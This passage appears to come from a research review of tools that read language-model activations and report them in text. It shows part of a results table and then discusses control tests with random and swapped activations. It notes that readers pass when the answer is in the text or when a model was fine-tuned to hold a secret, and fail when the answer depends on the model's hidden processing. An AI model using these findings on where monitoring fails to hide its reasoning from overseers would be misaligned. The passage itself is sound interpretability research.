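| Predictive Concept Decoders | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
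| UAV | Text suffices: facts and gists | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Failed: harmful requests, patient summaries |
| AVPO | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed: harmful requests, patient summaries |
| Self-explaining models | Text suffices: effects of overwriting activations | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Some of these entries come from arguments in earlier sections, not from ablations. The Activation Oracles' passes on secret words follow from the 5 percent ceiling, and the autoencoders' entry for the empty input follows from their positive reconstruction scores.

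The random vector has the fewest results, and the only pass in its column comes from the 5 percent ceiling. Its missing results matter less than those for the swapped activation, which tests much the same thing with less risk of disrupting the reader. Only four of the ten designs have a swapped-activation result, and they include both of the designs that failed outright. For UAV, AVPO, the adapters and the self-explaining models, researchers could run the swapped-activation test with activations they have already collected.

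Trained readers score much higher than untrained ones on the same questions. In the UAV comparison, the untrained readers, Patchscopes and SelfIE, had overall ROUGE-L scores of 0.06 to 0.07, and the trained readers had 0.20 to 0.29. Trained readers don't have as clear an advantage on the controls. In the test with invented people, Patchscopes and LatentQA both did slightly better on a target model that had never learned the facts. The trained designs have more passes in the table, but they have also been given more tests, many of them easier. Patchscopes might well pass a simple swap between texts about different topics. Training also improved UAV's reader on classification questions with the adapter's output removed, so some of the benefit of training doesn't depend on the activation.

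Whether a reader passes depends mostly on the task. Readers tend to pass when the answer is in the text, or when researchers have fine-tuned a model to hold one particular secret. They tend to fail when the text is the same or nearly the same across cases and the answer depends on what the model did with it: whether it noticed a missing fact, whether a hint changed its answer, or which part of a prompt caused an ordinary response. The test with invented people doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because researchers had implanted those facts too, but the reader had to report one of several attributes for each of many people instead of a single word.

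Most of the failures also come from later studies rather than from the papers that introduced the readers. The adapters and self-explaining models have no failures in the table, but all their results come from the papers that introduced them, so it may only be that nobody else has looked for failures.
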